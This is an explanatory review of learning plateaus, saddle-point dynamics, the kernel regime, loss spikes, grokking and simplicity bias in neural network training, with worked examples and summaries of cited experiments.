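# Plateaus and simplicity bias in early neural network training: what theory explains and where it fails

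## Three observations about training, and the terms needed to discuss them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. The loss is a single number that measures how far off the outputs still are. Often the loss falls fast at first and then ever more slowly, as an error does when each step removes a fixed share of it. In many experiments and mathematical models, however, the loss hardly moves for a long time, drops steeply, and then stalls again at a lower level. In these cases, the function the network computes early in training also looks simpler than the one it ends with.

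Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, listed three recurring observations about training:

1. Plateaus. A plot of the error against training steps shows long stretches in which almost nothing seems to happen, with rapid drops after them. The pattern is visible even when small steps or large batches of examples average out the randomness of training.
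2. Time-scale separation. A drop takes much less time than the plateau before it, and later phases of learning take longer and longer.
3. Simplicity bias over training, or "incremental learning" in their wording. Models from the first phases appear simpler than models from later ones.

Simplicity bias is the least precisely defined of the three observations. Berthier and colleagues cite three kinds of evidence for it: networks get the easier examples right earlier, the outputs of early networks correlate well with those of linear models, and in several simplified settings training passes through solutions in increasing order of complexity. Easy examples and nearly linear functions are simple in different senses, and Berthier and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the notion is "difficult to formalize". The claim also concerns only the order in which a network learns functions,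 so a network can pass through simple functions and still finish at a complicated one that has memorized noise.

Not every training run looks like this. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) point out in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that an architecture that learns in stages can also learn along a smooth exponential curve if it starts from different weights, and that the stages can depend on the data too. A good theory therefore has to predict when plateaus appear as well as explain why they do.

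### The network, its loss and the case for stopping early

Much of the theory concerns networks with two layers of weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of them, $u_i\cdot x$, and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$ to it. A common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$. The resulting values $\sigma(u_i\cdot x)$ are the network's internal features, which the output weights $a_i$ combine. The number of hidden neurons, $m$, is the network's width. If $\sigma$ were linear, the network would be a linear function of $x$, whatever its width.

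Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. With squared error, two different averages go by the name of loss:

$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\bigr)^2,\qquad L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl(y-f(x;\theta)\bigr)^2.$$

The training loss $\hat L$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples, and the population loss $L$ is the average over the distribution they come from. With real data nobody knows that distribution, so practitioners estimate $L$ by the test loss, which is the average loss on examples not used in training. A network generalizes well if its population loss is low, and the difference $L-\hat L$ is the generalization gap.

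The three observations matter in practice for deciding when to stop training. If the complexity of the network's function grows with training time, then choosing when to stop also determines how complex the function will be, as Berthier and colleagues note. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (Hoang, Berret and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off. At the start of training, $\hat L$ falls while the gap grows, so their sum has a minimum at some intermediate time, and early stopping tries to halt training there. The standard way to find that time is to monitor the loss on a held-out set.

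The rule has a known exception in networks with many more parameters than examples, where the test loss can reach a minimum, rise, and later fall below that minimum. Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent (an epoch is one pass through the training set). When this happens, stopping at the first minimum misses the later, lower loss.

### Gradient flow and saddle points

The gradient $\nabla \hat L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights a little way against it,

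$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla\hat L(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method that practitioners use in one variant or another, computes the slope on a small random batch of examples at each step, which is cheaper and noisier.

Theorists usually remove both the noise and the discrete steps. They measure time as $t=k\eta$, let $\eta$ shrink to zero, and obtain a differential equation, gradient flow:

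$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta).$$

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) places this among a family of useful limits. A vanishing learning rate gives gradient flow, and an unlimited batch size gives descent on the population loss. The second idealization is mild when training uses each example only once, because the network has no chance to memorize, but it becomes serious when training reuses the same data repeatedly.

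By the chain rule, the loss under gradient flow obeys $dL/dt=-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, so it never rises, and it plateaus only when the gradient is small. The gradient is zero at both minima and saddle points. At a saddle point, the loss still falls in some directions, so a small displacement is enough to escape, though slowly at first.

Training can plateau even in a network with a single neuron and no activation function. Let $f(x)=a\,u\,x$, let the target be $y=x$, and let the one-dimensional input have variance 1. The population loss is $\tfrac12(1-au)^2$. At $a=u=0$ both slopes are zero, but raising $a$ and $u$ together lowers the loss, so the origin is a saddle point. If training starts from $a=u=\alpha$ with $\alpha$ small, gradient flow gives $du/dt=u(1-u^2)$. Both weights then grow roughly as $\alpha e^{t}$ while they are small, and the loss barely changes for a long time. With $\alpha=0.001$,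 the loss stays above four fifths of its starting value until about $t=5.8$, then falls to one hundredth of its starting value within another 2.2 units of time. With $\alpha=10^{-6}$, the plateau lasts until about $t=12.7$, and the drop still takes 2.2 units.

The number $\alpha$ is the initialization scale, the typical size of the weights at the start of training. In real networks, these initial weights are random. Here the length of the plateau grows with $\log(1/\alpha)$. Wider networks have many saddle points, and the loss curve can look like a staircase when the initial weights are small. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025), neurons with tiny weights in two-layer networks slowly turn towards a useful direction during each plateau, and the loss drops when neurons' weights grow rapidly.

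### The kernel regime and feature learning

A large initialization scale leads to a quite different kind of training. Close to the starting weights $\theta_0$, any smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In the kernel regime, this approximation stays accurate until the end of training. The slopes $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ then serve as fixed features, and training only adjusts how the output combines them. They matter only through their overlap for pairs of inputs, $K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$. This is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step on the example $x'$ moves the output at $x$. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this lazy training because the weights hardly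 move while the loss falls a great deal. In feature learning, by contrast, the features change substantially to suit the task.

Weights that hardly move can still change the output of a wide network substantially, because many small changes add up. Suppose the output weights have size $1/\sqrt m$, which is the standard choice, and training shifts each of the $m$ hidden activations by $\delta$ in the helpful direction. The output then changes by $m\cdot(1/\sqrt m)\cdot\delta=\sqrt m\,\delta$, so a change of order one needs only $\delta\approx 1/\sqrt m$, which shrinks to zero as the network widens. With output weights of size $1/m$, the output changes by only $\delta$, so the activations must change by an amount of order one. Berthier and colleagues use this smaller scaling to study wide networks outside the kernel regime. Lazy training can also occur without large width. Chizat and colleagues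 showed that essentially any parametric model trains lazily if its output is near zero at the start and is multiplied by a large constant.

They also compared ordinary and lazy training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11, a standard image network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, another standard design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. The lack of feature learning may not explain the whole difference. The lazy networks failed to fit even their training images, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on them, and an older method with fixed random features had scored 84.2% on the same test.

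More recent experiments connect the contrast with plateaus. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) divided the network's output by a factor $\gamma$ and varied it from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$ in fully connected and convolutional networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers, with fresh data at every step. Training was kernel-like when $\gamma$ was small, but when it was large the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped, sometimes with further steps below. With large $\gamma$, the final accuracy matched or beat that at $\gamma=1$ if training ran long enough. The kernel was already changing to fit the task during the plateau, before the loss fell, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that the network has stopped changing.

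### Eigenvalues and singular values as strengths

It would be tempting to conclude that plateaus belong to feature learning alone. But Berthier and colleagues cite work in which kernel methods, too, show plateaus and drops when the input has many dimensions. To see where separate time scales could come from when the features are fixed, collect the kernel's values on the training examples in a matrix $H$, with entries $H_{ij}=K(x_i,x_j)$. Let $f_t$ be the list of the network's outputs on those examples at time $t$, and $y$ the list of targets. With a suitable unit of time, gradient flow on the squared error becomes

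$$\frac{df_t}{dt}=-H(f_t-y).$$

An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction $v_k$ that the matrix only stretches, $Hv_k=\lambda_k v_k$, and the factor $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue. The error along $v_k$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_k t}$, regardless of what happens along the other eigenvectors, so the eigenvalue acts as the strength of that direction. At $t=10$, the error has fallen by more than 99.99% along a direction with $\lambda=1$, but by only about 1% along one with $\lambda=0.001$.

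In this setting, the argument for early stopping becomes exact. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the effective degrees of freedom of the fit as $\sum_k(1-e^{-\lambda_k t})$. Each direction contributes the share of its initial error that training has removed, and the total keeps rising during training. Stopping at time $t$ keeps the directions with $\lambda_k$ well above $1/t$ and leaves out most of those well below it.

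Singular values serve the same purpose for a matrix that connects two different spaces. If a network has several outputs, the average products of target outputs and inputs form a matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[y\,x^{\top}]$, which we can always write as $\Sigma=\sum_k s_k\,q_k r_k^{\top}$. Each term links an input direction $r_k$ to an output direction $q_k$, and the singular value $s_k$ is the strength of the link. These singular values depend on the targets, whereas the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel at initialization depend only on the inputs and the initial network.

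No formula as simple as the sum above is available outside the kernel regime, but Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, reach a related conclusion about stopping. They study a network of large width $m$ with small initial output weights, trained on noisy targets that depend on one hidden direction of the input, and use the total size of the output weights as a proxy for complexity. The network learns the hidden direction in a time of order one, and training and test error fall together. The output weights become large enough to fit the noise only at times of order $m$. The training error then goes to zero, while the test error rises to that of a kernel method as the network loses the direction it had learned. Stopping is safe during the long period between these two times, which lengthens as the network gets wider.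 The derivation replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions and is not a full proof, though SGD runs on actual two-layer networks follow the predicted curves well. Montanari and Urbani doubt that one explicit measure of complexity can capture everything training does.

### Three families of explanation

In 2023, Berthier and colleagues sorted the existing explanations into three families: motion near singular points of the loss (saddle points and related degenerate sets), linear networks, and the kernel regime. They wrote that each captures "at best certain specific regimes". The first family attributes plateaus to the shape of the loss around a singular point, while the other two attribute them to a spread of strengths, though in different matrices. The families also rest on different simplified models: networks with few hidden neurons, networks without a nonlinearity and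 with more than one output, and very wide networks with a suitable initialization. Success in one of these models is therefore weak evidence about a network that fits none of them. Theorists, including Zhang and colleagues, have since extended the saddle-point account to convolutional and attention-based architectures. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still found no unified framework for models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights.

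## What it means for learning to be intermittent

Under gradient flow the loss never rises, so any intermittency must be in how fast it falls. This rate equals the squared length of the gradient. The curvature of the loss surface determines whether the rate can increase, and the choice of a linear or logarithmic time axis determines whether an increase shows up as a plateau on a plot. The three families of explanation differ on both points.

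### When progress can speed up

Write $g=\nabla L(\theta)$ for the gradient and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (not the kernel matrix that had the same letter earlier). For a direction $v$ of length one, $v^\top Hv$ is the curvature of the loss along $v$. It is positive where the loss bends upward, as in a valley, and negative where it bends downward, as on a hilltop. Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity $-g$, so the gradient changes at the rate $dg/dt=-Hg$, and

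$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\lVert g\rVert^2=g^\top\frac{dg}{dt}=-\,g^\top Hg.$$

Progress speeds up only where $g^\top Hg$ is negative, which means that the loss curves downward along the gradient. In the single-neuron network with both weights equal to $u$, the curvature along the gradient is $3u^2-1$, which is negative until $u^2=1/3$. The loss falls faster and faster until that point, where it is four ninths of its starting value, and then its fall slows down.

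A loss is convex if its curvature is never negative in any direction. The squared error of a linear model is the standard example. On a convex loss $g^\top Hg\ge 0$ everywhere, so the rate of decrease never grows and a flat stretch cannot come before a steeper one. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) proves this for gradient flow, including for smooth convex losses that lack second derivatives at some points.

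Whether learning plateaus can depend on the choice of loss. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a small reinforcement learning experiment in which an agent must pick the right one of two actions in each of two situations. When the agent learned from rewards for its own choices, many runs passed close to a saddle point and stalled there. When the same model was trained directly on the correct answers, with a loss that is convex in its weights, the plateaus disappeared. The paper defines a plateau as a point where progress has slowed to a small rate and is about to pick up again. This definition excludes the single-neuron plateau, where progress starts slow and immediately begins to speed up. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) calls the slow start an initial plateau and the later slowdown a secondary plateau.

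*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) reports the curvature of the loss during a plateau in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The network had to produce a short string from a cue that fitted $K$ different answers and a selector that singled out one of them. Its loss fell within a few hundred steps to $\log K$, the loss of guessing evenly among the $K$ candidates, and stayed there for thousands of steps. With $K=20$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on the plateau was about 2.8 and the smallest about $-0.005$. The network was therefore near a saddle point, not a minimum, and the downward curvature leading out was about 560 times weaker than the steepest upward curvature. Progress can speed up only if there is a negative eigenvalue, but the gradient also has to point far enough along the corresponding direction.

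### Ordinary time and logarithmic time

Plots of training often use a logarithmic time axis, because later phases can last a hundred times longer than earlier ones. On such an axis convex problems show plateaus too. Take a linear model with two independent directions of strength 1 and 0.0001, each starting with an error of 1. Each error shrinks exponentially at its own rate, so the loss is

$$L(t)=\tfrac12\left(e^{-2t}+e^{-0.0002\,t}\right).$$

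| Time $t$ | Loss | Rate of decrease per unit of $t$ | Rate of decrease per unit of $\ln t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.37 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.00010 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.184 | 0.000037 | 0.184 |
| 50,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0000000045 | 0.0002 |

The rate always falls in ordinary time. Plotted against $\ln t$, the same curve has two steps of equal height, centred on $t=0.5$ and $t=5{,}000$. Between them, the slope drops to about 1/300 of its peak.

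A loss curve has a different shape on a logarithmic time axis because, by the chain rule, $dL/d\ln t=t\,dL/dt$. Equal distances on this axis cover longer and longer stretches of training, so the curve steepens whenever $|dL/dt|$ falls more slowly than $1/t$. Even a loss that decays as a single exponential looks flat at the left edge of the plot, because little training has happened yet.

"Plateau" can therefore mean two things. After a plateau in ordinary time, the loss falls faster per step than it did during the plateau. When the plateau appears only in logarithmic time, each step reduces the loss by less than the one before, and the next drop is visible only because it lasts so long. In the two-direction example, the slow half of the loss falls from 95% to 1% of its initial size between about $t=260$ and $t=23{,}000$, so the drop takes about ninety times as long as all the training before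 it.

The distinction separates two conditions that Berthier and colleagues group under time-scale separation: later phases take longer, and a drop takes much less time than the plateau before it. The two-direction example meets only the first, but the scenario they propose meets the second. In that scenario, if $\varepsilon$ is the small ratio that makes the output weights learn faster than the hidden ones, the network learns the quadratic part of its target at a time of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, within a window of order $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, which is much shorter when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

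Anyone proposing a theory of plateaus has to specify which kind it explains. Training a kernel method on squared error is a convex problem, so a spread of eigenvalues can produce steps in logarithmic time but cannot accelerate the decrease of the loss that training minimizes. Motion near saddle points can produce both kinds. Linear networks with two or more layers, including the single-neuron network, can also produce both, because their loss is not convex in the weights even though their output is linear in the input.

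### Where the curvature argument stops

Real training takes finite steps. If the curvature of a convex loss never exceeds $M$, gradient descent with a step size below $2/M$ lowers the loss at every step, but the decreases don't always shrink from one step to the next. Barzilai and colleagues prove that they do shrink for step sizes up to $1.75/M$, and give an example in which this fails for every step size between $1.75/M$ and $2/M$. The loss in that example is $x^2/2$ up to $x=1$ and a straight line beyond, so $M=1$. From $x=-1.8$ with a step size of 1.9, the loss goes from 1.62 to 1.12 to 0.04, so the second decrease is about twice the first. The first step overshoots the minimum and lands on the far slope, so the example has one slow step rather than a long plateau.

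Sampling noise can also cause what looks like a plateau. On a convex problem, SGD with a constant learning rate stalls once the noise cancels its progress, and lowering the learning rate makes the loss fall again. A drop that coincides with such a change is therefore weak evidence about curvature. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to fill in missing entries of matrices. The loss stalled and then dropped suddenly although they had changed no settings, so this explanation doesn't fit their runs.

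The argument also doesn't extend to the test loss, which changes at the rate $-\nabla L_{\text{test}}\cdot g$. The two gradients can point in different directions, so the test loss can stall, rise or speed up while a convex training loss slows down smoothly. *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (2021) shows this with an exact solution for random-feature models, networks whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. When the model has many more features than examples, the test error has two plateaus far apart in time, while the training error seems to have a single time scale.

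### Loss spikes and the edge of stability

Loss spikes are sharp, brief jumps in the training loss that interrupt an otherwise smooth decline. They differ from plateaus because the loss rises. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, detects spikes using a rolling median over the preceding 1% of training. A rolling median removes brief jumps but preserves long plateaus. Spikes also occur late in training, with only 52% of those in the 32-billion-parameter model falling in the first 40%.

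Changing the optimizer is one way to test what causes loss spikes. Adam, the most common optimizer for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, and a setting called $\beta_2$ controls how slowly old gradients fade from that average. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces spikes to this average. In an 8-layer transformer whose loss spiked seven times, the average shrank before each spike at almost exactly the rate $\beta_2$ sets, as it would if recent gradients added almost nothing to it. Lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes rarer in that model and in a 187-million-parameter language model. Bad batches of data alone don't seem to cause spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which replaying the same batches from different checkpoints did not bring the spikes back. It also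 describes rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic as another mechanism.

The edge of stability is a regime in which the loss jitters over a few steps but still declines over many. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found it in networks trained on the full dataset at every step, so batch noise cannot cause the jitter. On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error along a direction of curvature $a$ by $1-\eta a$. If $a>2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$ and the weights swing back and forth more and more widely. In neural networks, the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches $2/\eta$, and then hovers there.

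Repeating the run with smaller steps and plotting the loss against $t=k\eta$ separates the two phenomena. The jitter disappears once $2/\eta$ is above any curvature the network reaches, whereas a plateau of the gradient flow keeps its length. This test can take a lot of compute. Under gradient flow, the largest curvature of one image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable run would need steps below about 0.0009. The jitter also makes the gradient a poor measure of progress. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), the squared gradient norm is much larger at the actual weights than along a smoothed path through them, because it includes the back-and-forth motion.

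### Epoch-wise double descent and grokking

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports epoch-wise double descent in large image networks trained with some labels replaced by random ones. Test error fell, rose to a peak around the time the network had just enough capacity to fit its training set, then fell again. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) explains this curve as the sum of two U-shaped curves, for parts of the model that reach their best point at different times.

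A plateau in the test error can be a mild form of the same effect. Nakkiran and colleagues often saw a flat stretch near the point of perfect fit when the labels were clean, and it grew into a peak when they added label noise. Adding label noise is therefore a useful test, within limits. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) analyses a model in which the effect requires a critical amount of noise, and stopping early works again above a second critical level. Training on fresh examples at every step is a more decisive check, because gradient flow then descends the population loss itself, which cannot rise.

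Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing from it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The model reached near-perfect accuracy on those entries in under a thousand steps but took nearly a million to do so on the other half. Gopalani and Hu (2025) point out in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* that grokking by definition requires a fixed training set, so it cannot occur when a model trains on fresh examples, though plateaus still can.

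Grokking can occur without a plateau in the training loss. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that it occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. That problem is convex, so under gradient flow the penalized loss never starts falling faster.

Yet the two can occur together. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model with one weak feature that always reveals the label and many random features that carry no information. The model multiplies the weak feature by a product of two weights, as in the single-neuron network, and each random feature by a single weight. It quickly fits most of the training labels with the random features and learns the weak feature much later. With 360 random features and 400 examples, the training loss after the first phase is, according to the equations,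 about a tenth of its starting value, which is low enough to classify nearly every training example correctly. The loss then stays almost flat until the model learns the weak feature, when the training loss and the test error fall together. This would be called grokking if only accuracy were plotted, or a plateau if only the training loss were. Neither name identifies the cause, so recording both curves is useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that measures that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy, can show a jump where the underlying change is gradual.

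### What changes inside a plateau

Gopalani and Hu removed most of these complications by training small transformers on fresh data. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The network has one attention layer, the component that sets how much each position in a sequence draws on earlier ones. They trained it on 256 new sequences per step, using Adam at a constant learning rate. The loss stalled and then dropped quickly to its best value.

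During the plateau, the network got the first output right, which only requires copying, but failed on the sums. It found similar partial solutions on other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a sequence into a prescribed order, it first produced the right items in the wrong order.

The wrong answers were also repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of output tokens were identical to the token that followed. The network's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes each output, became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly parallel). Neither pattern was present before training. Both faded as the network's attention gradually shifted towards the positions it needed. This shift was well under way between steps 50 and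 150, while the loss had barely moved.

To test whether slow attention caused the plateau, Gopalani and Hu intervened in training:

- They multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the first step. Training converged sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked at about 0.6.
- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 instead prolonged both the plateau and the repetition.
- They fixed the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the attention weights at their values from a finished run, and retrained the rest. The plateau all but vanished.
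- Fixing the later feed-forward layers or the embeddings at their final values, but not the attention weights, left a substantial plateau.

The last two comparisons are the strongest evidence that attention is the bottleneck. But multiplying attention by 10 also enlarges the gradients that reach the attention weights, so faster training in that case could be partly due to a higher effective learning rate.

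Repetition seems to come early because it is easy to learn. When the correct output was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, though the accuracy still had a short one. Repetition in the training data does not explain the effect, because the network also used only a few different tokens early on in a task whose correct outputs never repeat from one position to the next. Its hidden states in that task reached a similarity of 0.8.

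Gopalani and Hu found the same signs in real language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity of hidden states rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These checks cover those signs but not the loss curve, which can fall smoothly when it averages over many skills learned at different times.

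Why attention is slow to learn remains open, though Sahasrabudhe's measurements suggest one possible reason. As in networks that learn parity, internal change came before the drop, and the network began to use the selector about halfway through the wait. On the plateau, successive changes to the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04, which rose to about 0.8 at the drop. Training seems to move in no consistent direction across a nearly flat saddle until it reaches the shallow way down. Noise did not help the network escape the plateau, though it might help one escape a local minimum. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. Most of these figures come from single runs, and where Sahasrabudhe repeated a configuration with other random seeds, waiting times typically varied by 22% to 71% of their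 mean.

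## Experiments on what networks learn first

Testing for a simplicity bias over training requires choosing a measure of simplicity and tracking it through a run. Gopalani and Hu's transformers copied a number before they could add, but calling this progress from simple to complex relies only on an observer's impression. Since 2017, researchers have tried various measures, including some based on the training examples, the network's function, or the statistics of the data. These measures can disagree, so a network may become more complex by one while it does not change by another.

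### Easy examples and linear classifiers

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a two-layer network for one epoch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and repeated this 100 times with different starting weights and orderings of the data. Across runs, the network consistently classified many digits correctly and others incorrectly. When they replaced the images with random noise, examples differed in how often they were classified correctly by no more than chance would produce. With real images and random labels, examples still differed by more than chance, which suggests that the network found some shared patterns even there.

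Easy examples don't show that the network's function is simple, so Arpit and colleagues also measured how densely the boundaries between classes run through the data. They called a data point $x$ critical if some point $\hat x$ very close to it gets a different answer from the network:

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x)\neq\arg\max_j f_j(\hat x),\qquad \lVert x-\hat x\rVert_\infty\le r.$$

The critical sample ratio is the share of points in a dataset that have a nearby point the network classifies differently. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the ratio for held-out images rose gradually during training and then levelled off. It was higher for networks trained on noise. When some labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set. The ratio then climbed steeply as the network fitted the noise. The measured ratio is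 a lower bound, since the search for nearby points can miss some.

*Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (Liu, Lin and Jaggi, 2021) found that networks learn easy and hard examples at the same time, but learn the easy ones faster. A difference in speed is enough for networks to finish learning easy examples before hard ones, with or without plateaus, so the results above don't imply a separate phase for each.

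A second approach compares the network with a simpler model. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Let $Y$ be the true label, $F$ the network's answer and $L$ the linear classifier's answer. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $F$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is the reduction that remains for someone who already knows $L$. Their measure is the difference:

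$$\mu_Y(F;L)=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L).$$

If the network's answers add nothing to the linear classifier's, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. Nakkiran and colleagues found this to be nearly true early in training on several two-class tasks, until the network matched the linear classifier's performance. On one task, telling the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five, the linear classifier explained 0.80 of the network's performance when the network overtook it.

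That figure needs a baseline, because any two classifiers that are often right must often agree. Two classifiers with 75% accuracy and independent errors would explain about 0.24 of each other's performance. For the CIFAR-10 task, a random classifier as accurate as the linear one explained 0.31. The comparison somewhat favours the linear model, because several linear classifiers do about equally well on this task and Nakkiran and colleagues picked the one that best fitted the network at that moment. Still, there was no guarantee that even one linear classifier would fit so well.

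Later in training, $\mu_Y(F;L)$ stayed near its plateau even after the network had fitted every training example, so the network still got right what the linear classifier had got right. Simpler convolutional networks with two, four and six layers each explained the performance of an 18-layer ResNet up to some point, but not its later gains. The phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer models, and the six-layer model explained 0.72 of performance, compared with 0.40 for a random classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues left open which measure of complexity grows during training. They also warned that a network can agree with a linear classifier on real images even when its decision boundary is far from linear.

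### Low-order statistics before high-order ones

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that a classifier trained with SGD uses statistics of increasing order as training proceeds. This distributional simplicity bias, as they named it, concerns the data that shape the network's function rather than the function itself. The order of a statistic is the number of input values multiplied together before averaging. Means have order one, covariances between pairs of pixels have order two, and edges and shapes also depend on higher orders.

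They could work it out by hand for a single neuron that separates two classes. Let $m=\mu_+-\mu_-$ be the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance within the classes. Expanding gradient flow in powers of the weights $w$ gives, at the two lowest orders,

$$w\propto m,\qquad\text{then}\qquad w\propto\Sigma_w^{-1}m.$$

The first direction uses only the means. The second, Fisher's linear discriminant, also corrects for directions in which the classes are widely spread. The next useful correction depends on fourth-order statistics. In simulations, the weights turned towards these directions in the predicted order, and accuracy rose. The neuron's dependence on the data became more complex, but its function did not, because its decision boundary was a straight line throughout.

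No such calculation exists for deep networks, so Refinetti and colleagues made simplified copies of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet18 on each copy, from the same starting weights, and tested it on the real photographs:

- The crudest copy drew the images of each class from a Gaussian distribution with the right mean and covariance and no higher-order structure. Test accuracy matched that of training on the real photographs for about 50 steps.
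- Generative adversarial networks, one for each class, produced a more realistic copy. Here the match lasted about 1,000 steps.
- A copy sampled from a diffusion model, the most realistic of the three, kept pace for about 2,000 steps.

A two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer showed the same trend. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, also showed it, so random starting weights are not the cause.

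Only the Gaussian copy isolates a particular order. Any distribution with third-order structure beyond the Gaussian must also have higher-order structure, so the other two copies are better approximations in general, rather than copies that add only third- or fourth-order structure. They also matched the real run for longer than one would expect if the network used every detail of the third-order statistics, so perhaps only part of those statistics matters at that stage. Equal accuracy is also a coarse test, because two networks can score the same while making different mistakes.

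Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design. They trained on real images and tested each stage of training on artificial ones. To motivate this, they expanded the loss $\mathcal L(x)$ on an input $x$ around the mean input $\mu$. In one dimension the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L(x)]=\mathcal L(\mu)+\tfrac12\mathcal L''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}(x-\mu)^2+\tfrac16\mathcal L'''(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}(x-\mu)^3+\cdots$$

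The shrinking factors $\tfrac12,\tfrac16,\dots$ suggest that low orders matter first, though they don't prove it, since training can make the later derivatives large.

If a network uses only the means and covariances of images, changing them should change how it classifies an image. Belrose and colleagues edited CIFAR-10 images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. After 1,024 training steps, a ConvNeXt network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class. Random guessing would give 10%, and if the edits had no effect, the figure should be well below that, because the network would still recognize the original class.

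Conversely, removing all higher-order structure should not reduce such a network's accuracy. Accuracy peaked early in training on images of independently drawn pixels, and peaked later and higher on images that also had the right covariances. It then fell, often to below chance, so the loss on this artificial data was U-shaped. Accuracy fell only slightly on MNIST, where first- and second-order statistics are enough to generate recognizable digits.

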